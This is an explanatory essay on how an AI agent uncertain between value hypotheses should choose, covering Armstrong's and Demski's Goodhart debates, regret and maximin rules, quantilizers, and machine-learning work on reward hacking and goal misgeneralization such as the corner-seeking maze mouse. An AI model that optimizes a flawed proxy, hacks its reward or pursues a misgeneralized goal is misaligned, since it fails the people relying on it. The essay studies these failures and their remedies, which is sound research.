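Armstrong's robot lives on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. It has two candidate utility functions. The left function gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the right function gives a point for every turn on the right square. The middle square is worth nothing under either. The robot gives the left function a probability of 50.1% and the right function 49.9%, and it has no way of learning more. Because the left function is 0.2 percentage points more probable, the robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, for an expected 0.501 points a turn. If the right function is true, the robot gets no points.

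Armstrong grants that this feels wrong, but considers someone who wants only time on the right. Before the probabilities are known, she hears that a robot will be unsure between her function and one rival, and that hers is equally likely to be the more or the less probable of the two. Armstrong says she would agree that the robot should maximize the more probable function. She would object only after learning that hers was the less probable one.

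The arithmetic supports him. If the robot follows the more likely function, she has a 50% chance of getting one point every turn and a 50% chance of getting none, which averages 0.5 points per turn. If it shuttles between the two ends, it spends a quarter of its turns at each end and half in the middle, so she averages 0.25.

Shuttling is a weak alternative, though. A robot that stayed 1,000 turns at one end, crossed over and stayed 1,000 turns at the other would give her 1,000 points every 2,002 turns, or 0.4995 a turn, whichever function was more likely. She would give up almost nothing under this policy and would no longer risk getting nothing forever, so she would choose it if she disliked risk even slightly.

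Her agreement is also weak support for following probabilities. Armstrong points out that maximizing the *less* likely function, or one picked at random, would be just as good from her position, since she has an even chance of winning in each case. Following the more likely function is better only if the probabilities track the truth. Suppose the robot's weights are 90% and 10% and are calibrated, so the more likely function is true nine times out of ten. If her function is the true one, it has a 90% chance of being the more likely one, so she can expect 0.9 points a turn from a robot that follows the more likely function and 0.1 from a robot that follows the other.

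Readers on the forum later questioned the thought experiment. A system that maximizes time on the right chooses moves, and it is unclear what it would mean to ask for its opinion of another robot's policy. One suggested fix was to let the system influence the other robot. It would then "approve" of following the likelier function only in the sense that it would choose that policy over constant shuttling if it had to pick one of the two for the other robot before the probabilities were known.

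### The conditions for agreement

Armstrong does not think real agents are usually in the robot's position. He argues that people fear Goodhart effects because they know things about their values that the example leaves out.

One is that the true function may be likely to get a low weight. Designers worry that an agent will favour simple proxies that miss crucial features of what people want. If the agent's learning process penalizes complexity, even implicitly, the true function will tend to come second. Someone who knew that the true function had only a 20% chance of being the likelier one would expect 0.2 points a turn from Armstrong's policy, and would prefer even constant shuttling. Armstrong thinks designers should then find a way to raise the true function's probability or, failing that, make the agent treat the candidates more equally. He considers this the hardest condition to ensure.

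The functions must also be equally easy to satisfy, so Armstrong wants to rescale them before mixing. If a turn on the right were worth only half a point, the robot would go right only when the right function's probability exceeded two thirds. Armstrong compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. Among many candidates, an agent will put its effort into the few that are easy to optimize and not too improbable. "Humans have genuinely flourishing lives" is probably harder to optimize than a variable that only has that label.

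Finally, the functions must include any diminishing returns. In the original example, the millionth turn on the left is worth as much as the first. Armstrong replaces this with a reward of 1/(log(n) + 1) for the next turn on a square where the robot has already spent n turns. The reward falls slowly and is still about 0.13 after 1,000 turns. He also discounts later rewards slightly, so that the robot cannot put off one side forever. The robot then keeps returning to both ends as long as neither weight is zero. With weights of 90% on the left and 10% on the right, and ignoring travel time and the discount, it would first leave the left square after about 3,000 turns, when another turn there is worth less than a first turn on the right.

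Armstrong believes human values have diminishing returns, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Two small changes to the world may cancel out, but the same changes made a million times larger would typically leave it much worse. An agent that knew this would have a reason to avoid extremes. Flo, who summarized Armstrong's post for the Alignment Newsletter, found the factors convincing but thought it would be especially hard to predict how returns diminish in each case.

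Shah objects that a robot able to learn more should not act as if it could not. This also limits what anyone would agree to in advance. Knowing the true function would raise the robot's expected reward from 0.501 to 1 point a turn, so advocates of either function would want it to learn which one is true before acting, if it could.

### Compromise and harm

In the original example, whatever one function gains, the other loses. Armstrong changes this in two variants, each adding a pair of squares.

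| Square | Left function | Right function | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| First variant: compromise leaning left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
| First variant: compromise leaning right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |
| Second variant: left gains, right suffers | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.7016 |
| Second variant: right gains, left suffers | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6984 |

In the first variant, the robot settles on the compromise that leans left, although the left square scores highest under the left function alone. The compromise still yields 0.5 a turn under the less likely function. The robot would abandon the compromise only if the left function's weight exceeded 62.5%.

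In the second variant, the robot picks the square where the right function scores −0.1, so the losing function scores lower than if the robot had stayed in the middle. The advance agreement still holds because an even chance of 1.5 and −0.1 gives each function an expected score of 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 expected if the robot could use only the ends of the row.

With even chances, each side would accept a loss of up to 0.5 points a turn, because (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. But a robot with weights of 90% and 10% would accept a loss of up to 4.5 points under the less likely function, since 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.9, the value of going to the likelier end. Someone who expected to lose half the time would never agree to that, but someone who trusted the weights to be calibrated would, because if her function were true, there would be only a 10% chance that it was the one to lose. When the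 two functions' payoffs mirror each other, her calculation is the same as the robot's.

Flo worried that limited resources would usually put the functions in conflict. Armstrong replied that two parties can both gain even when resources are limited, as happens in most of the economy. He was more concerned about values that directly oppose each other, such as creating as many flourishing lives as possible and negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering matters. There may be no good compromise between such values, and a small error in the weights can send the agent to the opposite extreme.

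U3 loses 530 points when the agent chooses plan A over plan B, and no plan gives U3 a comparable gain while the other hypotheses lose. Suppose that someone who cares only about U3 does not yet know which hypothesis will get which of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent will choose plan A if U3 gets 0.1 and plan B otherwise. If all three weights are equally likely for U3, she expects (−500 + 30 + 30) / 3, or about −147. If she supposes that U3 is true and the weights are calibrated, the chance that U3 gets only 0.1 is itself 0.1, and she expects 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 30 = −23. Either way, she would prefer an agent that always chose plan B, which guarantees her 30, or even the status quo. By Armstrong's own test, someone who cares only about the losing hypothesis in the running example would not have agreed in advance.

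### Less than half the weight

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski had already quantified his worry that an agent may sacrifice one plausible hypothesis for the others. He argued that, on a first analysis, the agent is guaranteed to give the true utility function some consideration only if that function has a weight of more than one half.

One half matters because of how the agent compares plans. Suppose every function is on a scale from 0 to 1, the true function has weight p, and some plan scores 1 under it. That plan has an expected value of at least p, while a plan that scores 0 under the true function has an expected value of at most 1 − p. If p is above one half, the agent will never choose the second plan over the first. The guarantee is weak when p is only slightly above one half, because the chosen plan is guaranteed to score only at least 2 − 1/p under the true function. This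 minimum is about 0.04 at a weight of 0.51, 0.33 at 0.6 and 0.89 at 0.9. Armstrong's right function has a weight of 49.9%, so it has no such guarantee.

In Demski's even split between paperclips and staples, an agent with enough metal for 100 of either can expect a score of 50 whether it makes only paperclips or 50 of each. A tiny shift in the weights towards paperclips would make it stop making staples. The agent might look for an object that serves as both. With even weights, an object that counted fully as each would be worth making only if it took less than twice the metal of a paperclip. Demski suspected that the most efficient combined object could be much larger than either, because it has to include the critical features of both.

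Demski acknowledged that this is a worst case. The hypotheses left after learning are all plausible readings of the same evidence about people, so they should overlap a good deal, and it may be hard for a plan to be excellent under most of them but terrible under another. One commenter gave the example of an AI that is unsure whether people want endorphins or some richer kind of happiness. Pursuing the richer kind will probably produce plenty of endorphins too, whereas drugging rats satisfies only the endorphin hypothesis. Demski hoped researchers could turn this overlap into a guarantee, but he did not think it was quite enough on its own.

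Armstrong replied in a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the half-weight argument works only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If value collapses when any key ingredient is missing, the agent will usually avoid removing one because the expected loss is so large. He later explained that he had in mind a softened form of the minimum, the target that made the agent in his 2018 example so conservative. Demski agreed that more assumptions were needed but was reluctant to make them about resources.

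In the running example, U3's loss is not quite steep enough to block plan A. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the demand for rescaling. One simple method gives the best plan under each hypothesis a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Plan A would then score 0.9 and plan B 0.415, and U3 would need a weight of more than 39% to block plan A, instead of about 11%. This method reduces U3's enormous loss to the same size as U1's ordinary gain. Other methods would weaken the reply less, but any method that stops one hypothesis from dominating because its values are large also limits how much a fragile hypothesis can count against a plan. Armstrong's picture avoids much of this difficulty because every candidate in it values all the features to some extent, whereas U1 counts only human welfare.

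### The same argument about people

Economists have debated agreements like these since the 1950s, with people in place of value hypotheses. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a planner who chooses for a whole society. As Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber summarize it in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (2022), a planner who follows expected utility theory and the ex ante Pareto principle must rank policies by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities. Under that principle, she prefers a policy that gives everyone a higher expected utility.

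The mixture is a weighted sum of the same form, with probabilities as the weights. Armstrong's case against shuttling also resembles an appeal to the Pareto principle, since before the weights are known, both sides expect more from the alternative to shuttling. However, the principle does not rank plans A and B, because U3's supporters never expect to gain from plan A.

Harsanyi also asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. In a society of ten where six people hold U1, three hold U2 and one holds U3, someone with an equal chance of being each person would face the same odds as the agent and choose plan A. If she had an equal chance of holding each of the three value systems, she would choose plan B, as an agent with equal weights would. Both choices are impartial in some sense, so impartiality alone doesn't determine which odds to use.

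In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) objected that a weighted sum ignores whether people had a fair chance. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the sum is the same whether a doctor gives it to the first patient or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives the second patient a chance.

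Armstrong's robot ranks functions through a learning process rather than a coin toss. If that process could just as easily have ranked the right function first, it was equivalent to a coin toss, and supporters of the right function had their chance. But they had no chance if a penalty on complexity was always going to put that function second.

After a fair coin toss, the losing patient no longer has an equal chance, so fairness might seem to require another toss, and then another. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* describes this charge of inconsistency and a reply by Epstein and Segal, who let the planner's decision depend on the past, so that once she has tossed the coin she need not toss it again. By the same reasoning, people who accepted Armstrong's policy could not demand new weights merely because they had lost. They could still ask the agent to respond to new evidence,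 since evidence, unlike another toss, bears on who is right.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the Pareto principle itself. They consider choices in which one policy gives everyone a slightly higher expected value while another does much more for those who end up worst off. Their example is a decision about mammograms that the US Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009.

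Suppose exactly one of two people will fall ill, and each is equally likely to. Under the first policy, the sick person ends up at 20 and the healthy one at 100, so each expects 60. Under the second, the sick person ends up at 50 and the healthy one at 65, so each expects 57.5. Both people do better in expectation under the first policy. But a planner who gives priority to the worst off might well choose the second if she knew who would fall ill, and her choice would be the same whichever person it was. She therefore already knows what she would do with full information, and according to this argument she should do it now.

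In the society of ten, this argument counts against plan A. A planner who cares most about whoever ends up worst off would choose plan B if she knew who held U3, whoever it was, so not knowing gives her no reason to switch to plan A. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure which single hypothesis is true. With full information, the agent would choose plan A under U1 or U2 and plan B under U3, so it can't know in advance which plan that would be.

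Whether the loser would have agreed may also depend on how it is described. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined, because the same party can have different prospects under different descriptions. "The right function" had an even chance of winning, but "the less likely function" had none. Armstrong's policy gives the first an expected 0.5 and the second 0, compared with 0.25 for both from shuttling. The supposed unanimous agreement therefore survives if a policy has to be better under only one suitable description, but not if it has to be better under all of them. The paper favours a "supervaluationist" reading, which in its usual sense is the stricter one, and finds that the looser reading turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. Armstrong could reply that "the less likely function" is an unfair description because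 it refers to the result of the draw, but he would then need a rule for which descriptions count.

### Whether the agreement binds anyone

A utility function cannot make promises, and nobody consulted the right one. Its supposed consent is a claim about which policy has the higher expected value from a particular starting point. That claim can show that a rule was not rigged against one side, but it cannot create the obligation that a real promise would, and it has no force against people who would have refused from a fair starting point.

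When the hypotheses are guesses about a single set of values, the only losing party is the designers themselves, who have lost what they valued if U3 is true. Their actual weights already favoured plan A, which explains why they accepted the gamble without any need for an imaginary agreement. Going back to a time before they had those weights would mean ignoring evidence they now have, and they would need a reason to let a less informed choice overrule a better informed one.

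The argument is weaker when the hypotheses describe the values of different people. The person who holds U3 in the society of ten never had an actual chance of holding U1. She might accept that under other circumstances she would have cared only about human welfare, and still deny that this permits anyone to destroy what she cares about now. The argument is stronger over a long series of decisions in which her side sometimes wins at the others' expense. But Plan A irreversibly destroys nearly all the wild land at once, so no later decision could compensate her.

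Designers could also let the less likely hypotheses influence the decision itself. A commenter under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates represent moral theories in proportion to their probabilities and negotiate with one another. If U3's delegates held a tenth of the seats, they could offer to support the others on matters that barely affect wild land in return for votes against plan A. That offer would matter only if the agent had other decisions to make. If the only vote were a simple majority vote between plans A and B, the delegates for U1 and U2 would have no reason to give way.

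## What regret adds

If U3 is true, plan A brings −500 and plan B would have brought 30, so plan A has a regret of 530. Neth calls this quantity ideal proxy loss, and it is unrelated to the agent-regret that Williams's lorry driver feels. Many complaints about the agent's choice are based on this number. But plan A has zero regret under U1 and U2, and judging the plan requires combining all three numbers. Its expected regret is their average, and its worst-case regret is the largest of them. Plan A has the lowest expected regret of the three plans and the highest worst-case regret.

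### Expected regret

Write M1, M2 and M3 for the most that any available plan would bring under each hypothesis. The expected regret of a plan *a* is

ER(a) = p1 × (M1 − U1(a)) + p2 × (M2 − U2(a)) + p3 × (M3 − U3(a))

= (p1 × M1 + p2 × M2 + p3 × M3) − EV(a).

The sum in brackets is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the highest expected value. In the running example, the sum is 60 + 30 + 3 = 93, which gives expected regrets of 53 for plan A, 58.5 for plan B and 93 for plan C. Minimizing regret, weighted by the agent's own probabilities, therefore means choosing plan A.

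Expected regret is still useful for other purposes. Plan A's 53 points, for example, are the value of knowing which hypothesis is true.

Regret can also measure how much damage a flawed proxy does. In *satchlj's shortform*, the forum user satchlj asked whether Goodhart's curse is really that bad. If an agent chooses among n plans using a proxy whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its expected regret is around σ√(2 ln n). With σ = 1, that is about 3.7 for a thousand plans and 5.3 for a million, so searching a thousand times as many plans raises expected regret by only about 40%. If smarter agents also have more accurate proxies, expected regret might even fall.

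One commenter agreed about the formula but said it covers only regressional Goodhart, because it assumes that errors are independent of true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which the commenter cited, makes that assumption because its subject is the regressional variant. Another commenter recalled a slogan that Goodhart is about generalization, not approximation, because in the standard examples the proxy is not even roughly correct outside a certain range. A third gave the example of an elderly person standing up. Each movement starts from where the last one ended, so a small misjudgement can grow into a fatal fall within a second. Someone who had only seen the person stand safely would badly underestimate the possible loss.

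satchlj later added a note to the post that begins "It's bad", but kept a more modest conclusion. Designers may not need a proxy that is nearly free of error, only one with almost no extreme errors, though this too may be unrealistic.

The running example does not meet that condition. Plan A's value has a standard deviation of 180 points by the agent's weights, so the 540-point shortfall under U3 is three standard deviations. A normal distribution would produce a shortfall that large about once in 740 cases, but in the table the chance is one in ten.

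### Worst-case regret

Minimax regret, which dates to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the plan with the smallest maximum regret, whereas maximin selects the plan with the best worst-case result.

| Plan | Expected regret | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, radical | 53 | 530 | −500 |
| B, balanced | 58.5 | 65 | 30 |
| C, status quo | 93 | 100 | 0 |

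Both rules select plan B, and neither uses the probabilities. Even if U3 had a weight of one in a million, plan A's largest regret would still be 530 and both rules would still select plan B, although plan A would be worth about 65 points more on average.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose every plan brought 1,000 points less under U1, perhaps because U1 counts some harm that has already happened. The worst results would then be −900 for plan A, −965 for plan B and −1,000 for plan C, so maximin would select plan A to limit a loss that the agent can do almost nothing about. The regrets would not change, because the 1,000 points cancel in the subtraction. The best argument for regret over maximin is that regret measures only what the choice can affect.

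Minimax regret depends on the scale of each hypothesis, but the result here is fairly robust. Plan A's largest regret would fall below plan B's only if U3's payoffs were shrunk to less than an eighth of their size. If every hypothesis were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, plan B's largest regret would still be the lowest, at 0.65 compared with 1 for each of the others.

### How a rejected plan can change the choice

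Suppose the agent finds one more option, plan E, which brings 700 points under U1 and −1,000 under both U2 and U3. Its expected value is 20 and its worst result is −1,000, so it loses by both of those standards. It also has by far the largest regret:

| Plan | Regret if U1 | Regret if U2 | Regret if U3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, radical | 600 | 0 | 530 | 600 |
| B, balanced | 665 | 65 | 0 | 665 |
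| C, status quo | 700 | 100 | 30 | 700 |
| E, extreme | 0 | 1,100 | 1,030 | 1,100 |

Minimax regret now selects plan A, even though plans A and B are unchanged and the agent does not intend to carry out plan E. Plan E raises the best available score under U1 so much that both plans now have their largest regret there, 600 points for plan A and 665 for plan B. Plan A's regret of 530 under U3, which had ruled it out, no longer affects the choice.

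Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin avoid it because the score they give a plan doesn't depend on the other plans. Even if plan E shows how much is at stake under U1, as a defender of regret could say, plans A and B both forgo at least 600 of those points, which is no reason to prefer one to the other. The problem is serious for an agent that searches widely, because its choice could depend on which bad plans it happened to consider. Someone who could add plans to its list could change its choice by adding only plans it would reject.

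### Building the caution into the mixture

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong gave a more general reply to worst-case rules. Designers who adopt such a rule need a reason to expect it to outperform the mixture. If they have one, he argued, they can use it to improve the mixture, and the agent can then weigh that concern against everything else.

His example has three groups of variables. Some are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount. Some may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and the valuable things have no value if a necessary one drops below zero. The rest, such as suffering, do rapidly growing harm as they get worse. The agent knows the groups but not which members of each matter.

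Suppose that n of the N candidates in the necessary group are necessary and one candidate drops below zero. The mixture reduces the value of everything in the first group by a fraction n/N, which is the chance that the candidate mattered. An agent that maximizes the minimum over all possible utility functions treats the candidate as certainly necessary. In Armstrong's example, only one of a trillion trillion candidates matters, and this agent would protect every one of them, whatever it had to sacrifice. If one had already dropped below zero, the agent would give up nearly everything of ordinary value for a tiny chance of restoring that candidate.

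Armstrong admits this comparison is a little unfair, since he built the mixture with care and then took a crude minimum. He thinks a minimum built with the same care would end up close to the mixture. He also sees a practical case for the cruder rule, because people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs. He describes his general claim as "not fully proven".

The reply works well for many of the reasons designers might prefer plan B. If they think the table understates the harm of irreversible damage, they can lower plan A's payoff under U3 from −500 to −560, and the agent will choose plan B. If they suspect U3 is slightly more likely than the agent believes, raising its weight to 0.11 has the same effect. In either case, the agent would go back to plan A if U3 turned out to be very improbable, whereas an agent using minimax regret would not. The reply works less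 well for designers who accept every payoff and probability but still dislike the gamble, as risk-averse decision theories allow.

A commenter raised a different objection, that planning against an opponent one can't predict looked much more like worst-case reasoning than like Armstrong's averaging. Suppose an opponent has planted landmines along the possible routes between two places, and a driver knows how many there are but not where. If the driver could predict the opponent, ordinary probabilities would be enough. Otherwise, the driver has to work out the most damaging placement, because the opponent will have chosen it. Say there are three routes and one mine, which works half the time. A driver whose route the opponent can predict has a one in two chance of setting off the mine, and picking a route at random lowers that to one in six.

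The same analysis applies to the three original plans. Suppose an opponent chooses which hypothesis is true to maximize the agent's regret, and knows the agent's policy but not the result of any random choice it makes. If the agent always picks plan B, the opponent picks U1 and the regret is 65. If the agent picks plan A with probability about 0.109 and plan B otherwise, its expected regret is about 57.9 whichever hypothesis the opponent picks, and no other policy guarantees less. The opponent's best policy is to make U3 true with probability 0.109, the weight at which plans A and B tie.

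This partly supports Armstrong, since a mixture with that weight on U3 never ranks the cautious policy below any other. But an agent that maximized this mixture would be indifferent between the two plans, so it would have no reason to randomize in the proportions that protect it.

Human values are not normally chosen by someone who wants the agent to fail. In the comments under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski suggests that an opponent could still arise inside the agent if its search through a very rich set of hypotheses found one that was itself pursuing a goal. He adds that no real opponent is necessary. An adversary is a convenient way to describe a guarantee that must hold under every hypothesis, and designers may accept somewhat worse decisions on average to get that guarantee.

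### Quantilizers and the weighted product

Demski's example of useful randomization is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of policies in a base distribution, such as the plans human planners would be likely to propose. *Another view of quantilizers* explains the appeal with a paperclip factory. Making more paperclips usually makes the factory more useful to its owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number is probably doing something the owner would hate.

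Suppose human planners would propose plan A 1% of the time, plan B 19% and plan C 80%. If their proposals are ranked by expected value, the top 10% consists of all the proposals for plan A and nearly half of those for plan B. A 10% quantilizer therefore picks plan A 10% of the time and plan B 90% of the time. Its expected value is 35.05, compared with 40 for the agent that always picks plan A.

In return, the designers get a limit on expected loss. A quantilizer never makes any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any loss that cannot be negative, its expected loss is therefore at most 1/q times the human planners'. If U3 is true and plan A loses 500 points, the expected loss is 5 points for the planners, 50 for the 10% quantilizer and 500 for the maximizer. The limit holds even if nobody knows which hypothesis is true or has thought of U3.

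The limit is only as good as the base distribution. Maxwell, who had defended Bayesian methods in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, objected that most of the best 1% of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would still be worth very little. Demski replied that a quantilizer samples actions, not arrangements of atoms. Its randomness is more like a robot sending random commands to its motors than a planner steering the planet to a random state. If the base distribution consists of familiar behaviour, the quantilizer mostly stays in familiar situations, at least if no other powerful system is changing the world. He did not claim this assumption was entirely reasonable. He liked that designers who are more certain of the utility function can safely choose a smaller q and optimize harder.

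Demski's weighted product uses the weights as exponents and needs no randomness. If an agent following it has enough metal for 100 paperclips or staples in total and the weights are equal, it makes 50 of each, because √(50 × 50) is larger than the product for any other split. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it makes 90 and 10. Under this rule, a weight reserves a share of the outcome for its hypothesis, at least when the hypotheses compete for one resource in this simple way.

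The rule is closer to Armstrong's position than it first seems. Ranking plans by the product is the same as ranking them by the weighted average of the logarithms of their utilities, which is a mixture of hypotheses. Taking logarithms makes losses near zero utility count for much more, so the caution is part of the utility functions, where Armstrong would want it.

### Worst-case rules in machine learning

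People who train agents rarely have a list of hypotheses with probabilities. They usually have one proxy reward and a rough idea of how wrong it might be, so a rule that considers every reward near the proxy suits their situation. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) developed two such methods in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They first generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. In each, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward to make proxies at various distances from the true one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and later fell as they optimized harder for the proxy.

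An agent's possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function points in some direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy through the interior raises both. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the designers are confident that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. They can keep training as long as the proxy rises fast enough per unit of change in behaviour to guarantee that every reward within that angle is rising too. The threshold is sin θ times the fastest possible rate, or half that rate if θ is 30 degrees. In the experiments, stopping there always prevented the fall, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Beyond the stopping point, one candidate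 reward would almost surely start to fall while most of the others kept rising. The designers give up the gains on those others to protect the one, as someone does who picks plan B to protect U3.

Karwowski and colleagues also give an upper bound on the regret. If both rewards have length 1, the regret is at most D − d cos θ, where D is the greatest distance between any two behaviours and d is how far training has moved the agent from its starting point. With D = 2, d = 1 and θ = 60 degrees, the bound is 1.5. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the bound approaches D, however far the agent has moved.

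The paper's other method trains directly for the highest worst-case reward, which is provably equivalent to maximizing the proxy minus a penalty on the part of the agent's behaviour at right angles to it. Both methods rely on an assumed angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the real angle is larger, early stopping may protect no better than ordinary training.

Later work on maximin varies the set of candidates. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations a trusted reference policy visits. In five environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that keeps behaviour close to the reference policy. But the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy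 never visits, so an agent judging by that worst case would reject plan A, which nobody has ever tried, whatever the evidence for U1 and U2. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another worst-case method and tests it on language-model safety.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret in place of worst-case value. Their simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner, and still go there competently when the cheese is somewhere else. If the cheese is outside the corner in at most 1% of the training mazes, and training stops once the average reward is within 1% of the best possible, the result can be a mouse that seeks the corner.

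The remedy is an adversary that chooses mazes where the mouse's regret is high. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more of those until it learns. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward, for any mix of the mazes. An adversary that looked for low rewards could pick mazes where no mouse can reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them.

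In the experiments, the share of revealing mazes ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With the cheese usually in the corner, standard training failed until the share reached about 10%, while every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. When the most flexible adversary could calculate regret exactly, it succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero. In practice, it would have to estimate the best possible reward from the best the agent has achieved so far. In a harder task with keys and chests, these estimates were inaccurate enough that standard training did better than the same adversary.

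These results do not count against choosing plan A. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward for the true goal during training, so the uncertainty in their setup is about situations, not values. The mouse can also see which maze it is in, so a single policy can be best in all of them. A perfect maximizer of average reward would find that policy too, if every maze had some chance of appearing. The regret-based adversary compensates for imperfect training. Even with perfect training, the agent in the table would have no plan that is best under every hypothesis.

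Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a problem closer to the agent's. A language model has to commit to a way of answering before anyone knows how far its learned reward differs from what people want. The paper's method trains the model to minimize the largest regret that an imaginary adversary could cause by changing the scores of the possible answers by a limited total amount.

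Suppose three answers have scores of 10, 8 and 2, and the adversary can change the scores by 4 points in total. A model that always gives the top answer has a worst-case regret of 2, because the adversary can raise the middle score to 12. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the top answer 75% of the time and the middle answer 25%, which lowers the regret to 1.5. Maximin would split evenly between the top two, as if their scores were equal. Minimax regret still uses the proxy's ranking, which is why Wang and colleagues consider it less pessimistic.

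Models trained with the regret-based method reached a peak score of 1.43 on a separate "gold" reward that stood in for true quality, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard methods and 0.79 for maximin. This is good evidence that too much pessimism can hurt performance, but weaker evidence for regret as a principle, because it comes from one benchmark and the gold reward is also only a stand-in for what people want.

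### Whether the agent made a mistake

Worst-case regret gives the designers a reason to prefer plan B, but it does not reveal anything the agent overlooked, because every regret is calculated from payoffs that were in the table before the agent chose. The rule gives a different answer because it does not use the probabilities. If the probabilities are any good, leaving them out needs a justification. Without an opponent, the most plausible justification is that the designers do not fully trust the probabilities.

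Designers can use regret to account for partial trust. Suppose again that they know only that the weight on U3 lies between 0.05 and 0.2. At 0.2, plan A's expected value is 54 points below plan B's. At 0.05, plan B's is 35.25 points below plan A's. To minimize the largest shortfall, they should choose plan B. If the range were 0.05 to 0.15, plan A's largest shortfall would be only 24.25 points, so they should choose plan A. When there are two serious contenders and one uncertain weight, this method always chooses the plan with the higher expected value at the midpoint of the range, so maximizing expected value under some mixture would lead to the same choice.

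If the agent ignored good reason to doubt its weight of 0.1, its choice can be criticized because it mishandled the evidence. If the weight was sound, people who fault plan A for its regret of 530 are asking for protection against the worst case, which would lower expected value by 5.5 points. That can be a reasonable thing to want, but not providing it doesn't mean the agent failed by the standard its designers gave it.

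## Telling bad luck from a bad prior after the event

A disaster under plan A was bad luck if the agent's weight of 0.1 on U3 was sound, but if the evidence warranted a much higher weight, the agent had a bad prior. People can treat the disaster as evidence about whether the prior was sound without committing outcome bias, although the disaster cannot make a reasonable choice unreasonable.

### Learning from one disaster

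Suppose the designers think there is an 80% chance that their method of assigning weights is sound, so that hypotheses with a weight of 0.1 prove true one time in ten, and a 20% chance that it is badly wrong, so that such hypotheses prove true half the time. The agent carries out plan A, and U3 proves true. Before the event, the chance of a sound method and a disaster was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance of a bad method and a disaster was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The chance that the method is bad therefore rises from 20% to 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%. If plan A had gone well, it would have fallen to 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12%.

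But designers with this much doubt should not have approved plan A. Their doubt raised the overall chance of disaster to 18%, above the 10.9% at which plans A and B tie.

| Doubt about the method beforehand | Overall chance of disaster | Better plan | Doubt after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4% | A | 5% |
| 5% | 12% | B | 21% |
| 20% | 18% | B | 56% |

Plan A is better only if the doubt is below about 2.3%, and a disaster would raise a 2.3% doubt to only about 11%. In this example, designers who were right to approve plan A would still have good reason to blame a disaster on bad luck.

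That changes if the method might also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the designers think there is a 10% chance that hypotheses with a weight of 0.1 prove true half the time, a 40% chance that they never do, and a 50% chance that the method is sound. The overall chance of disaster is still 10%, so plan A is still the better choice. But a disaster would raise the probability of the first case from 10% to 50%. Designers can therefore reasonably approve plan A and still seriously doubt their method if the plan ends in disaster.

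All of this depends on someone finding out that U3 is true, which may never happen if U3 is about what matters regardless of what people think. Nobody learns anything new about values from seeing the ruined land, because the agent knew in advance what plan A would do to it.

In *The calibration question*, Lad (1984) suggests that people may reasonably attribute particular bad experiences to luck, but must balance this against a sense of how inadequate their knowledge is. That balance is hard to strike after a single case.

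### Calibration over many cases

A longer record is more informative. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose an agent carries out 20 independent plans, each with a stated 10% risk of disaster. If the stated risk is correct, the agent should cause two disasters on average, and the chance of five or more is only about 4%, so five disasters would cast doubt on the stated risk.

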